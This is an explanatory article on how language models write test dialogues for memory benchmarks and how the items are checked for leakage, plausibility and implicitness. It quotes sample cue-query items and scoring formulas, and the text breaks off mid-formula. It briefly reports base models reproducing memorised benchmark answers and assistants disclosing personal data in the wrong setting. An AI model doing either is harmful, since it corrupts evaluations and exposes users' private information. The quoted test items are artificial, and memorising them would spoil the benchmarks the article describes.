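# Test dialogues written by language models, and the checks for leakage, plausibility and implicitness

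## What a generated test dialogue is and what can go wrong with it

A generated test dialogue is a conversation written by a language model and used to test language models. Many test long-term memory, meaning whether an assistant that has talked with someone for weeks still takes account of what that person said at the start. Researchers collect the dialogues into benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. They use these to test plain models, which read the whole conversation, and memory systems, which store pieces of it and fetch those that look relevant to the latest message.

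The simplest memory items ask for a fact, such as the name of the user's dog, which the user mentioned earlier. A newer kind of item tests memory less directly. *Locomo-Plus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who is preparing for an important exam and says they want to minimise distractions. Many unrelated turns later, the user asks whether to start a popular new TV series. Out of context, both "yes" and "no" are sensible replies, and only someone who remembers the exam can see that the series is a bad idea for now.

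### The parts of an item

The early remark about the exam is the *cue*, which contains the information the test depends on. The question about the series is the *query*, which some papers call the trigger. The two form a *cue-query pair*, and the unrelated conversation between and around them is the *background history*. LoCoMo-Plus takes its background history from LoCoMo, an older benchmark of long conversations.

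Since the user never asks about the exam, the item has no single correct answer, so Li and colleagues define a set of acceptable answers. The cue creates a constraint $c$, here "avoid distractions until the exam", and the set is $A_c = \{a \mid a \text{ is consistent with } c\}$. It includes advice to save the series for afterwards or to watch one episode a week as a reward, but not "Go for it, the first season is great". In practice, an *LLM judge*, a language model that accepts or rejects answers against written criteria, decides which answers pass. Its criteria are narrower than the formula because a reply must acknowledge the cue or adapt to it, and a generic reply counts as wrong. "Skip it, the reviews are poor" fits the constraint only by luck, so it belongs to $A_c$ but the judge should reject it, which seems right for a memory test.

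In February 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model Li and colleagues tried, scored about 72% on LoCoMo's factual questions and 26% on the new items. By September, the memory system in *JustMem* (2026) had reached 62.59% on the 401 new items. These scores measure memory only if the items are sound, because queries that no reader could connect with their cues would also produce low scores.

### Why models write the items, and why the output needs checking

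Test data is now often synthetic because human annotation is expensive and slow, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). A *generator*, the model that writes the test items, is cheap to use. Based on the token counts in *Synthetic Interaction Data for Scalable Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), one generated conversation takes about 17,700 output tokens, which cost roughly 25 cents with GPT-5.2 and 14 cents with GPT-4.1.

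Privacy law, consent requirements and data-governance rules make real conversations hard to collect, share and reuse, as *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (2026) points out. Real chat corpora also lack labels for exactly who revealed which fact in which turn. Owolabi (2026) needed these labels for *SocialMemBench*, a benchmark of invented group chats. A generator can instead plant each fact at a known place. *SMMBench* (2026) gives finer control by simulating the conversations first and inserting the evidence afterwards, so its developers decide where the evidence appears and how the speakers mention it. With the exam item, a researcher could place the cue ten or a thousand turns before the query without changing anything else.

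The output can still contain errors. *We audited LoCoMo* (penfieldlabs, 2026) found 99 errors in LoCoMo's 1,540 reference answers, or 6.4%. One answer specifies a Ferrari 488 GTB, but the conversation has only "this beauty" and a caption about a red sports car. LoCoMo-Plus reuses those 1,540 questions unchanged and adds its own. Faulty items also seem to be more common among the questions that look hardest. In *Route to Remember* (2026), five memory methods all failed the same 97 questions, and for 34% of these the reference answer could not be recovered from the cited evidence.

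Another possible problem is *self-bias*, the advantage a model has on a benchmark it wrote or graded. Li, Du and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keep It InMind* that a connection a model generates is by definition one that models find natural, so the model under test will tend to find it too. For this reason, they took most of the connections in their benchmark, InMind, from public documents.

### Leakage, plausibility and implicitness

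*Leakage* is any way to reach the right answer without using the ability being tested. Suppose the user asks, "Should I start that new series, or would it distract me from my exam?" The query contains the cue, the exam, so a system with no memory can answer it. Leakage can also be subtler, as in "Would it be irresponsible of me to start a new series right now?", which repeats nothing of substance from the cue but has a tone that points to the answer. A generator prompt printed in *Personal Visual Memory from Explicit and Implicit Evidence* (2026) bans words that match the correct option. It also bans openers such as "Given my diet", which signal that something in the system's memory is relevant.

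Leaks can also occur outside the cue-query pair. LongMemEval, another memory benchmark, takes its filler conversations from other datasets. *Convomem Benchmark* (2025) objects that these differ in style from the conversations that contain the evidence, so a system could find the cue by style alone.

*Plausibility* means that real people could have had this conversation. It covers wording, situation and consistency. The exam item fails on wording if the user interrupts a question about a leaking tap to say, "I am currently preparing for an important examination and therefore wish to minimise all distractions." It fails on consistency if the background history shows the user celebrating the end of their studies a day earlier. Li and colleagues had to guard InMind against such inconsistencies, for instance a cat owner in a history where the user has no pets.

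Generated items that look fine individually can still differ from real conversation as a group. The synthetic messages in *MemArena* (2026) are about three times as long as real ones and contain a question about four times as often. Much of the difference in length arises because people spread one thought over several messages. When consecutive messages from the same speaker are merged, the ratio falls to about 1.3. The high rate of questions is by design. Synthetic conversations can also differ in tone. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) reports that they came close to real counselling transcripts in how much people disclosed overall, but showed less emotional volatility.

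*Implicitness* means that nobody in the dialogue states the cue, or its bearing on the query, so the system has to infer it. The exam item loses this property if the user says at the start, "I have a big exam coming up, so if I ask about a new TV series, tell me to wait." The system then only has to remember and follow an instruction. In *TriggerBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took items in which the user mentions something in passing, such as a cello in the trunk of a taxi, and added an explicit request for a heads-up. GPT-4.1's accuracy on these items rose from 57.4% to 100%.

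Benchmarks differ in which half of that definition they use. The exam user states the cue openly and leaves out only how it bears on the series. Likewise, in InMind the user reports a tree-nut allergy and later asks for a macaron recipe, and neither message mentions that macarons contain almond flour. In SocialMemBench the fact itself usually goes unsaid, and a reader has to infer it from behaviour, complaints or deflection. *CUE-Mem* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) goes further and puts the cue in the background of pictures and voice messages, such as a cat meowing while the user talks about something else.

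### Two other meanings of leakage

The word "leakage" has two other uses in work on the same kinds of systems. One comes from the general theory of evaluation. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) defines leakage broadly as any feature of a test that lets a model use information it should not have. This includes both the careless query about the exam and *contamination*, where the test items are in the model's training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) covers 20 benchmarks and reports that some base models, the raw models that developers later refine into assistants, reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were absent from their input. Giving no credit for those items changed the ranking of the models.

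No model can have seen a freshly generated dialogue until someone publishes it. But the query can still leak the exam by mentioning it, and a model can still answer from general knowledge. *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* (2026) found that, without retrieving any documents, models could answer 31–78% of questions that require several linked facts. General knowledge doesn't include an invented user's exam, but common sense can still lead to the right answer, because a cautious model might advise anyone against starting a long series.

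Privacy researchers use "leakage" to mean *disclosure*, where an assistant passes on personal information in the wrong setting. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) gives the example of medical history in a loan application. In *HEAMS* (2026), a model with the user's information in its context disclosed about 51% of the personal fields that the task ruled out, compared with about 1% for a model with no memory. Disclosure is a fault in the system, and the test item may be sound. The terms are clearest if "leakage" means only the flaw inside an item and the other two problems are called contamination and disclosure.

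### How the three properties pull against one another

Removing the words that the exam query shares with its cue soon makes the query sound unnatural. A writer told to avoid anything close to "exam" and "distractions" might produce "Everyone at work is obsessed with the same thing, should I give in?" This leaks nothing, but a person who wanted advice would say what the thing was. Some published items have a similar problem. In one from LoCoMo-Plus, the user gives up sugary drinks after a cousin's diabetes diagnosis. The query, months later, is the user's remark that they hardly recognise the person who once grabbed whatever sounded good. It avoids the cue's revealing words, but it isn't a request, and a friendly reply from someone who had never heard of the cousin would probably strike most people as fine.

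Groff (2026), in *Memory That Looks Forward*, roughly measured how rare natural low-overlap pairs are. A language model wrote 48 dialogues, each with a commitment and a later situation that made the commitment relevant. It had no feedback on *embedding similarity*, a measure of how close two texts are in meaning, computed as the cosine between the vectors an encoder model gives them. Groff called a dialogue hard if the commitment ranked in the bottom half of the earlier turns by similarity to the later message. Only 17% of the first batch were hard, as were only 29% of the second, which the model wrote with guidance to avoid shared names. A fixed similarity limit that Groff had used earlier would have discarded 85% of the dialogues. The sample is small, and the dialogues are a model's approximation of natural conversation, which Groff checked by reading six of them. The results still suggest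 that a benchmark with a strict similarity filter consists largely of unusual conversations.

For some abilities, word overlap between the cue and the query is part of the test. In three of TriggerBench's categories, more than 94% of cue-query pairs share no content words. The figure is 5% for items that test a rule the user has laid down, because a query can hardly test a rule without mentioning its subject. If the exam user had said "no television on weeknights", the query would need to involve television. Zhang and colleagues kept these items and reported the overlap. GPT-4.1 scored 96.2% on them, against 57.4% on items about a temporary situation, and they attribute the high scores on rule items to the shared words. To keep the dialogues natural, they left out the control versions for two of the five categories. In a control version, the problem has already gone away and the assistant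 should keep quiet.

One weakness of the exam item is that someone worried about an exam would quite likely mention it when asking about a series. InMind mostly avoids this by using connections that the user may not know about. For example, a cat owner who asks whether lilies would make a good centrepiece may not know that many lilies are toxic to cats, and so would naturally not mention the cat. As a result, the benchmark is narrower and leans towards health and safety.

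Hiding the cue too well makes the item unanswerable. A reader can still guess at an exam from "I've bought earplugs and told my flatmates not to knock until June". After "The library stays open until midnight now", an assistant could reasonably recommend the series. Hu and colleagues repeat weak cues across sessions until together they provide enough evidence. Zhang and colleagues instead use two checks. A *sufficiency check* tests that a model can answer the query correctly when shown the cue, and a *necessity check* tests that it cannot do so when the cue is hidden. On InMind's indirect queries, GPT-5-mini got 84.0% right when shown the cue, while no memory system scored above 14.4%. Most of that gap must come from failing to find the cue. The 16% that GPT-5-mini got wrong may reflect gaps in the model's knowledge or flaws in the items.

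A generator also needs the answer to write an answerable query, and information from the answer tends to leak into the text. Chen and Wang (2026), in *The Price of Scale in Proactive Memory Recall*, had a model replace direct questions with everyday messages for which an old memory would be useful. Their leakage filter kept 385 of 419 messages, but they still list the model's access to the answer as a limitation. *Query rewriting*, which turns a conversational question into one that a search engine can use, has the same problem. In *Can Synthetic Query Rewrites Capture User Intent Better than Humans* (2025), access to the answers made the rewrites more accurate but also introduced names that the dialogue had never mentioned. Human rewrites had a leakage rate of about 6%.

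### The usual order of work

Most teams write the test items first, filter them automatically, have people check them, and then insert them into a long history. For LoCoMo-Plus, a generator writes short cues and people keep those worth remembering. The generator then writes queries for them, and an automatic filter removes pairs with high *lexical overlap*, the share of words that two texts have in common, or high embedding similarity. People check that a helpful reply depends on the cue, and the surviving pairs go into LoCoMo conversations with a set gap between cue and query. InMind follows a similar order, except that a model compares each new fact with the shared background history before the experts see it. This matters because a reviewer who reads only the pair cannot notice a clash with the history. The cue then goes into the middle of a 47-session history, and 38 more sessions pass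 before the query. CUE-Mem builds its conversations first and writes the questions afterwards. The last step is a necessity check, in which two models each answer every question three times without the history, and Hu and colleagues drop the question if all six answers are correct.

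## How a language model is made to write the dialogues

Developers of memory benchmarks have used several starting points for generating dialogues, including the name of a category, a plan written by an expert, a passage from a public document and a profile of an invented person. Each has different problems.

### Free generation from a category

For LoCoMo-Plus, Li and colleagues give the generator little more than the name of one of four *relation types*, which describe how an earlier remark can bear on a later one. In a causal item, an earlier event affects a later one, and in a state item, a physical or emotional state influences later behaviour. Goal items depend on a long-term plan, and value items on a belief.

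The prompt for the cues has four components. The role setting describes the model's job as writing short conversational cues to test recall. The task logic specifies dialogues that fit the relation type and defines each type in one line. The constraints require exactly two lines, in which speaker A mentions a memorable event with a distinctive detail and speaker B reacts briefly in a way that closes the conversation, presumably so that the snippet can be placed inside a longer dialogue without leaving a topic unfinished. The output format is JSON, a structured text format that programs can read.

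Five commercial models write the dialogues: GPT-5-nano, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They run at a temperature of 0.7, which lets them sometimes choose a less likely next word, so their outputs vary. The length limit is 256 tokens (word fragments), and there are 50 samples per relation type. Fifty dialogues don't fit into 256 tokens, so a full batch must take several calls.

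After people discard the cues that aren't worth remembering, a second prompt gives the model one of the remaining cues and asks for five queries. Each must take a different angle and be something Speaker A says in the first person at least a week after the cue. The query should create some conflict or contrast with the cue, sound natural and unrelated to it, and reuse none of its nouns or verbs. It should also be something "humans can recall from, but similarity-based retrievers cannot". A retriever is the part of a memory system that fetches stored text.

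This prompt's weak point is that it allows a query to be "a statement, feeling, question, or reflection". None of the four sample items Li and colleagues print includes a question. In one, the user is saving for a vintage convertible and says months later that their happiest moments come from camping trips, not from buying things. A model could reply sensibly to this without remembering the cue, as it could to the remark about sugary drinks.

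Zhu and Yang (2026) point out in *LLM-Driven Multi-Turn Task-Oriented Dialogue Synthesis for Realistic Reasoning* that a fixed prompt often produces outputs with limited diversity. To increase diversity, LoCoMo-Plus uses the temperature, a mix of models and an instruction to vary the topics, but the generator still has no outside material to draw on.

### Expansion of expert seeds

For TriggerBench, Zhang and colleagues wrote 82 *blueprints* by hand and had a frontier model produce more of the same kind. A blueprint is a plan for an item and contains no dialogue yet. The one about the cello has these parts:

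- **Story:** The user takes a taxi to a cello lesson. The cello is too large for the back seat, so it goes in the trunk (the cue). Thirty minutes later the user arrives and gets ready to leave the taxi (the query).
- **Hidden risk:** The user may walk off without the cello.
- **Variations:** In one, the driver reminds the user, so the assistant should keep quiet. In the other, the user also asks whether to buy flowers for the cello teacher.
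- **Labels:** These give the reminder that a good assistant would offer and key words for scoring, such as "cello", "instrument" and "trunk".

The team then turns each blueprint into a dialogue by placing unrelated turns between cue and query. The average dialogue has about 16 turns and 2,500 tokens. Because the blueprint already contains the variations, a program can derive most of the extra items. For the distracting version, the program keeps the original query word for word and adds the second request at the end, so a lower score can't come from a change in the query's wording. After discarding 35 faulty blueprints, Zhang and colleagues had 488, which gave 1,265 test items.

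Expert seeds show the generator what a good item looks like, but they also limit what it produces. The final set has about six blueprints for every seed, and the easiest way to expand a seed is to swap the object. Two examples that the team wrote to calibrate its judge illustrate the risk of near-duplicates. One user has left a cello in a taxi trunk, another has left a stethoscope bag, and both announce their arrival in the same words. A system that handles one example will probably handle the other, so if the expanded blueprints include many such near-duplicates, the benchmark contains fewer independent tests than its size suggests.

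A plan that works for one kind of item can also spoil another. TriggerBench includes items about deadlines, such as cell samples that must go into a centrifuge in 45 minutes. In a version with no problem to warn about, the user would have to say something like "I will wait until 14:15 before going to lunch". This would reveal the calculation that the item tests, which is one reason the deadline items have no such version.

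### Extraction from public documents

The InMind benchmark comes from a separate group, whose first author is also called Li. The group sampled 3,380 passages from public sources such as food-allergy guidance, workplace-safety rules and product recalls. They based the share of each subject area on an analysis by the AI developer Anthropic of 37,657 conversations in which people sought personal guidance.

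The generator reads one passage at a time and first decides whether it supports an item at all. If it doesn't, the generator returns a reason and nothing else. Without this way out, a model would have to invent a connection whenever a passage contained none. If the passage is suitable, the generator fills in a record with eight fields:

| Field | Content in the macaron item |
|---|---|
| First entity | Tree-nut allergy |
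| Second entity | Macarons |
| Relation | Macarons usually contain almond flour |
| Explanation | Why the allergy should change the answer |
| User's message | "I have a tree nut allergy." |
| Assistant's reply | A short acknowledgement |
| Direct question | A request to recall the allergy |
| Indirect query | A request for a macaron recipe |

The direct question shows whether a system stored the allergy, so researchers can tell whether it lost the fact or failed to use it. The prompt also contains four worked examples. In one, a user's job requires a tight-fitting respirator, and the later query is about growing a beard. The generator may use only knowledge that the passage states, and common sense doesn't count.

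Gemini 2.5 Flash did most of the extraction, and three other models added variety. Together they produced 1,000 candidates, of which 113 reached the final benchmark, about one for every 30 passages. Experts wrote another 12 by hand for areas where public sources were limited.

Besides its low yield, the method has the problem that the passage determines the question. In one item based on a recall notice, a parent of three young children asks whether a particular brand of chest of drawers is worth buying. The expected answer cites a recall from 2026. A model whose training ended earlier could retain the detail about the children and still be unable to cite the recall, although it might warn that furniture can tip over.

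### Starting from a profile

The generator for CUE-Mem invents a person before it writes any conversation. Hu and colleagues begin with a short persona description from an existing collection and proceed as follows:

1. A model expands the description into a profile with basic attributes, relationships, pets and preferences.
2. It proposes 6–8 preferences that the user will never state. It then proposes 6–8 that the user will state openly, with the unstated ones as a list to avoid, so that the two sets don't describe the same habit.
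3. It spreads these preferences over 30–45 events, each of which combines one stated and one unstated preference. A stated preference appears in at least two events and an unstated one in at least three.
4. A program checks the plan for missing preferences, unsuitable pairings and leaks, and returns a list of errors. The model gets at most two rounds of repair.
5. The model writes the events in order of date, taking account of earlier ones, and then a dialogue with at least eight turns from each side. The team creates the pictures and sounds from the same plan.
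6. Other prompts produce the questions once the history exists.

The temperature is 0.2 when the model assigns preferences to events, where it has to copy them exactly, and 0.8 when it writes events and dialogue. For a user who keeps succulents, an event might centre on a pet playing on the living-room floor. A blue-green plant is just visible on the windowsill at the edge of the photo, but neither speaker mentions it.

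Because everything about a user comes from one profile, the conversations are connected in a way that freely generated ones are not. But an oddity in a profile also affects every question about that user, and CUE-Mem has 2,674 questions about only 20 users. The process also has many steps, and each can introduce errors. Only 44.56% of the initial candidates passed the automatic and human checks, which covered the script, pictures and sound as well as leakage.

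Zhu and Yang use a variant for dialogues that test reasoning. A model invents users with roles, goals and problems, then simulates what each one does, using information from a search engine. The resulting list of actions becomes the user's memory, and two models play the user and an assistant. Users with different experiences should have different conversations. A memory test would need a different setup, because the model that plays the assistant also sees the list of actions and could mention something the user has never said.

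### One item from each method

The table shows how each method might treat the same connection, namely that people should take out contact lenses before swimming. **These items are an illustration and don't come from any benchmark.**

| Method | What the generator receives | Cue | Query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free generation | The relation type "state" | "I finally got my contact lenses in without crying." "Ha, that's a big step!" | Weeks later: "I'm going to spend all of Saturday in the lake." |
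| Expert seed | Hand-written blueprints, including the one about the cello | "My glasses snapped this morning, so I'm wearing my contacts." | "We've reached the lake. I'm going straight in." |
| Public document | Health advice to remove contact lenses before swimming | "I wear contact lenses every day." | "I'm trying open-water swimming this weekend. Any tips?" |
| Profile | A persona, which the model expands to include contact lenses | A lens case at the edge of photos from three sessions | "Which of these would suit the user for a day at the lake?", with prescription goggles among four options |

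With free generation, the output contains no explanation of why contact lenses shouldn't be worn in a lake, so a reviewer has to work out the connection. The blueprint would contain the expected reminder and a version in which the user has just taken the lenses out. Extraction would keep a link to the health advice so an expert could verify it. The profile item is the hardest to write because no single photo is strong evidence that the user wears lenses, and the lens case might belong to a flatmate.

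### Why instructions alone don't stop leakage

InMind's prompt restricts both messages in a cue-query pair to prevent leakage. The user's first message must not mention the object that the query will name, or hint at its topic. The query must name the object, leave out the fact and its obvious synonyms, and share only function words such as "the" and "of" with the first message.

Li and colleagues also limit what the assistant can say in reply to the cue. A model that reads about a nut allergy is likely to list foods to avoid, and the list could include macarons. The reply can therefore acknowledge the fact in one or two sentences but must not give advice.

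The order of writing can also help prevent leakage. The LoCoMo-Plus generator writes the cue before any query exists, so the cue can name the query's object only by chance. The query can still name something from the cue, because the generator sees the cue when it writes the query. For CUE-Mem, the dialogue prompt includes the full list of the user's unstated preferences, with instructions not to mention them. The model needs this list to know what to avoid, but the list also puts every forbidden word into the prompt.

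These instructions reduce some kinds of leakage, but plenty remains. A similarity filter removed 700 of InMind's 1,000 candidates, though not necessarily all for breaking the rule about shared words, since the filter also rejects pairs that are close in meaning. The experts who reviewed the later candidates still found queries that disclosed their own answers, and rewriting these was their most common revision.

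LoCoMo-Plus has the same problem. Two of the four sample items that Li and colleagues published reuse a noun from the cue, although the prompt includes an instruction to avoid this. In one, the user's boss yells at them over a mistake, and weeks later the user describes a new workflow that will prevent "the same mistake". In the other, a user who turns down clients for the sake of "my team" later talks about protecting "my team" from burnout. Both items passed a similarity filter and a human review. The overlap in the second is probably harmless, but in the first, a reader can tell from "the same mistake" that there was an earlier one.

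A rule about words can't prevent every hint. One InMind user follows halal dietary rules and later asks whether there is "anything special" about the capsules of a new medicine. The two messages share no content words, but the question draws attention to the capsules' ingredients, and a well-informed model might mention gelatin without remembering anything about the user.

The instructions are also hard to follow because naturalness and low overlap conflict. A generator that can't manage both will probably allow more overlap, because the easiest natural query to write is one that refers back to the cue. It also can't easily judge the result as a reader who hasn't seen the cue would. CUE-Mem's program avoids part of this difficulty by checking the plan for leaks before the model writes any dialogue.

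### Insertion into a long history

Most finished pairs then go into a background history, which requires choosing the gap between cue and query. For LoCoMo-Plus, the generator proposes a gap of a week to several months, and Li and colleagues place the query at a matching distance from the cue. InMind uses the same position for every item, at the end of the ninth session. This is about a fifth of the way through by number of sessions, though Li and colleagues call it the middle. A fixed position exposes every system to the same interference, but the scores can't show how much the distance matters.

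In TriggerBench, Zhang and colleagues stretched their everyday dialogues to between 20,000 and 100,000 tokens. GPT-4o gave the right reminder in more than 90% of cases when it saw only the cue and the query, but in fewer than 40% at 100,000 tokens. It still answered at least 98% of direct questions about the cue correctly. Developers can therefore make such a benchmark much harder by adding filler, without changing the cues or queries.

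The type of filler also matters. In the shorter TriggerBench dialogues it is *topic-aligned*, meaning that it forms a coherent conversation on one subject but contains nothing about the hidden problem. In one item, the user mentions an anniversary toast planned for exactly 4:45 PM during a long conversation about photography. In the query, sent at 4:35, the user says they have been reorganising camera files and asks for the time. A memory system that searches for turns similar to the query finds many about cameras. Three of the four systems that the team examined on this item retrieved only turns about photography and missed the toast.

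For the longer versions, Zhang and colleagues take filler from existing datasets. Most everyday items get conversations from MultiWOZ, a collection of dialogues about travel plans and bookings. Items about an interrupted task get worked solutions to maths and coding problems, and items about software get records of coding agents at work. For the everyday items, they exclude snippets with time expressions so that they can add their own timestamps in the right order. They also discard any filler that contains the item's key entities. For the cello item, these include "trunk" and "taxi", so a booking for another taxi can't serve as a reminder of the cello or mislead a search.

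A filter for key entities doesn't catch related words, so a conversation about a violin would pass. It also doesn't make the filler resemble the rest of the dialogue. In the items about forgotten objects and similar risks, the original turns average about 157 tokens, whereas the turns added for the 40,000-token version average about 29. A system could use length alone to narrow down where the cue is. Convomem raises a similar concern about style in LongMemEval. Filler can also make the timing odd. The cello blueprint allows 30 minutes for the taxi ride, but the long version adds about 1,250 turns, so the user and the assistant exchange some 40 messages a minute unless the timestamps also lengthen the ride.

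In CUE-Mem, the generator writes the whole history from the profile, so cues don't need to be inserted. This should also make cues less likely to contradict the user's life. But Hu and colleagues can't simply move a cue to a different distance, because later events build on earlier ones and the same cue recurs in at least three events.

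## Measuring overlap between the early remark and the later question

Generators often break the rule against shared words, so developers also measure how similar each query is to its cue and discard pairs that are too similar. Some measures count shared words, while others compare the meaning of whole texts.

### Counting shared words

The simplest measures treat each text as a set of content words. The *Jaccard coefficient* is the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across the two sets. The *overlap coefficient* is the number of shared words divided by the size of the smaller set.

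$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}\qquad O(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{\min(|A|,|B|)}$$

For TriggerBench, Zhang and colleagues compute both coefficients after removing stopwords (very common words such as "the" and "from") and words with fewer than four letters. Suppose the exam user says, "I'm preparing for an important exam and have to minimise distractions." The cue becomes {preparing, important, exam, minimise, distractions}. The careless query "Will watching a new series distract me from my exam?" becomes {watching, series, distract, exam}. The sets share one of eight distinct words, so the Jaccard coefficient is 1/8. The smaller set has four words, so the overlap coefficient is 1/4.

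This count treats "distract" and "distractions" as unrelated. *Stemming*, which cuts words down to a common root, merges them. The sets then share two words out of seven, and the coefficients rise to 2/7 and 2/4. Stemming doubles one score and more than doubles the other, so a cut-off means little unless the developers also say how they prepared the text.

The table gives the stemmed scores for the careless query and three others.

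| Query | Jaccard | Overlap | Does it leak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Will watching a new series distract me from my exam?" | 2/7 | 2/4 | Yes, it repeats the cue |
| "Will a new series hurt my test results?" | 0 | 0 | Yes, through a synonym |
| "Would it be irresponsible of me to start a new series right now?" | 0 | 0 | Yes, through its tone |
| "Should I start watching that new series everyone is talking about?" | 0 | 0 | No |

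A score of zero therefore doesn't show that a query is clean. The score also misses leaks through short words. "I adopted a cat yesterday" and "Are lilies safe for my cat?" share only the word "cat", which the four-letter rule removes, so this obvious leak scores zero.

Message length also affects these scores. In the LoCoMo-Plus item about a mistake at work, the query repeats one revealing word from the earlier remark, but the two messages contain about 16 different content words between them. The Jaccard coefficient is therefore only about 0.06, half the unstemmed score of the careless exam query. The overlap coefficient depends less on the longer text, but one shared word can raise it sharply when the other text is very short. If a query's only content word is "exam" and the remark also contains it, the coefficient is 1.

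### Giving rare words more weight

Both coefficients count every word equally, although "exam" reveals more than "start". *BM25*, a formula that search engines use to rank documents, gives more weight to rare words. For a query $q$ and a document $d$, which here is the cue, a common version is

$$\mathrm{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{w\in q}\mathrm{IDF}(w)\,\frac{f(w,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(w,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{L}\right)}$$

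$$\mathrm{IDF}(w)=\ln\left(1+\frac{N-n(w)+0.5}{n(w)+0.5}\right)$$

Here $f(w,d)$ is the number of times the word $w$ occurs in the document, $|d|$ is the document's length and $L$ is the average length. $N$ is the number of documents in the collection, and $n(w)$ is the number that contain the word. The constant $k_1$ limits how much repetition adds to the score, and $b$ controls the correction for length.

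If the history has 500 turns, the cue is of average length, and "exam" occurs in two turns, the fraction in the first formula equals 1 and the careless query scores about 5.3 for the word "exam". If the user is a student who mentions exams in 100 turns, the same word scores only 1.6. This makes sense for search, because "exam" no longer singles out the cue. But the score of a pair then depends on the collection around it, and BM25 has no upper limit that would suggest a cut-off. Like the simpler coefficients, it gives no credit for synonyms.

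### Comparing meanings

Embedding similarity compares the vectors, or long lists of numbers, that an encoder gives two texts. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) gives the formula for a query $q$ and a stored memory $m$, where $e(\cdot)$ is the vector from the encoder:

$$\mathrm{sim}(q,m)=\frac{e(q)^{\top}e(m)}{\|e(q)\|\,\|e(m)\|}$$

The top line multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom line divides by their lengths. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a cosine of 0. Real encoders use many more numbers per text, such as the 384 produced by MiniLM, a small encoder popular in this field.

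Embeddings can catch the synonym in "Will a new series hurt my test results?" as well as looser associations. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes NoLiMa, a benchmark with 58 pairs, each pairing a hidden sentence with a question that avoids its words. In one pair, the hidden sentence is that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The two share no content words, but many texts mention the opera house together with the city, so an encoder trained on them may well place the sentence and question close together.

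Cosine similarity mostly reflects topic, and it can't show whether an early remark changes the right answer to a later question. Chen and Wang tested this with the TriggerBench control items in which the problem has been resolved. They set a similarity threshold so that a system intervened in about 4% of cases when they had deleted the cue. When the cue was present but the problem had been resolved, the system intervened in 14–17% of cases.

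Word counts are still useful alongside embeddings. In another of Chen and Wang's tests, a system had to find the one relevant message among 128, with a 5% false-alarm rate. With direct questions, it succeeded in 50% of cases using tf-idf, an older relative of BM25, and in 32% using cosine similarity from a small encoder. A filter that uses both measures should therefore catch more than either alone.

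None of these measures catches the tone of the query about being irresponsible. Finding that kind of leak takes a necessity check.

### What the benchmarks filter and measure

For LoCoMo-Plus, Li and colleagues score each pair of cue and query with BM25 and the MPNet encoder, to remove queries that repeat or paraphrase the cue or allow a reader to reconstruct it. Their paper gives neither the cut-offs nor the number of pairs removed. It refers to an appendix for the filtering criteria, but the appendix covers only prompts and generation settings. Readers therefore can't judge how strict the filter was, though the item about the mistake suggests that it wasn't very strict about single words.

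The InMind team used BM25 and MiniLM and dropped a pair if either score showed an obvious match. Li and colleagues don't give a numerical cut-off here either, but the filter removed 700 of the 1,000 candidates. Some of the surviving pairs have related topics. In one, a user preparing for a pilot's medical exam asks about taking antihistamines. In another, a user who has just accepted a job at Google asks about buying Apple stock. A better encoder might connect the remark to the question in either pair.

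TriggerBench has no similarity filter. Zhang and colleagues instead computed cosine similarities for the finished items with the encoder bge-base. The last column of the table comes from Chen and Wang, who later checked how often the cue was the user message closest to the query.

| What the items test | Average Jaccard | Pairs with no shared content word | Cosine of cue and query | Cosine of query and filler | Cue is the closest message |
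|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten objects and similar risks | 0.005 | 94% | 0.480 | 0.467 | 13% |
| Deadlines | 0.001 | 98% | 0.464 | 0.473 | 37% |
| Interrupted tasks | 0.002 | 96% | 0.489 | 0.428 | Not given |
| Software | 0.021 | 58% | 0.553 | 0.456 | 67% |
| The user's own rules | 0.139 | 5% | 0.627 | 0.516 | 71% |

The careless exam query, with an unstemmed Jaccard coefficient of 0.125, would be a typical rule item. For the first three rows, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the cue is about as close to the query as background noise is. For the deadline items, for example, they compare a similarity of 0.464 between cue and query with a second figure of 0.473. Their text describes the second figure as the similarity between cue and filler, but their detailed results list it as the similarity between query and filler and give 0.511 for cue and filler. The example still holds, because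 a memory system compares the query with each stored turn, which makes the similarity between query and filler the right benchmark for the cue.

On that comparison, however, their conclusion doesn't fit the interrupted tasks. The cue scores 0.489 and the filler 0.428, a difference larger than the standard deviation of either figure, even though these items hardly ever share a word.

### Why the cue's rank matters more than its average score

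A memory system fetches the few turns that score highest, so whether it fetches the cue depends on the cue's rank among the turns of the same dialogue. Averaging scores over many dialogues can hide these ranks. If the cue ranks first in a third of the dialogues and far down in the rest, its average score may look no different from the filler's.

Something like this seems to happen with TriggerBench's deadline items. In both the deadline and the forgotten-object dialogues, the user sends about eight messages before the query, so a cue with no special similarity to the query would rank first in similarity about 13% of the time. Forgotten-object cues rank first at about that rate. Deadline cues rank first in 37% of cases, although their average similarity to the query is slightly lower than the filler's, possibly because cue and query both tend to mention time. Chen and Wang used smaller or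 larger encoders from the same family as bge-base, so the difference in encoder could also explain part of the gap.

Retrieval results in Zhang and colleagues are consistent with this. A standard system that fetched the six most similar turns found the cue in 72% of the forgotten-object items and 57% of the deadline items. Six turns picked at random from dialogues of this length would include the cue about 38% of the time. In the distracting versions, the rates fell to 24% and 15%, because the second request made the search favour other turns. A filter that scores only the core of a query can therefore misjudge how easily a search will find the cue in the final item.

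The length of the history changes the rank as well. Suppose each unrelated turn has a probability $p$ of scoring higher than the cue, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of $N$ unrelated turns does so is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

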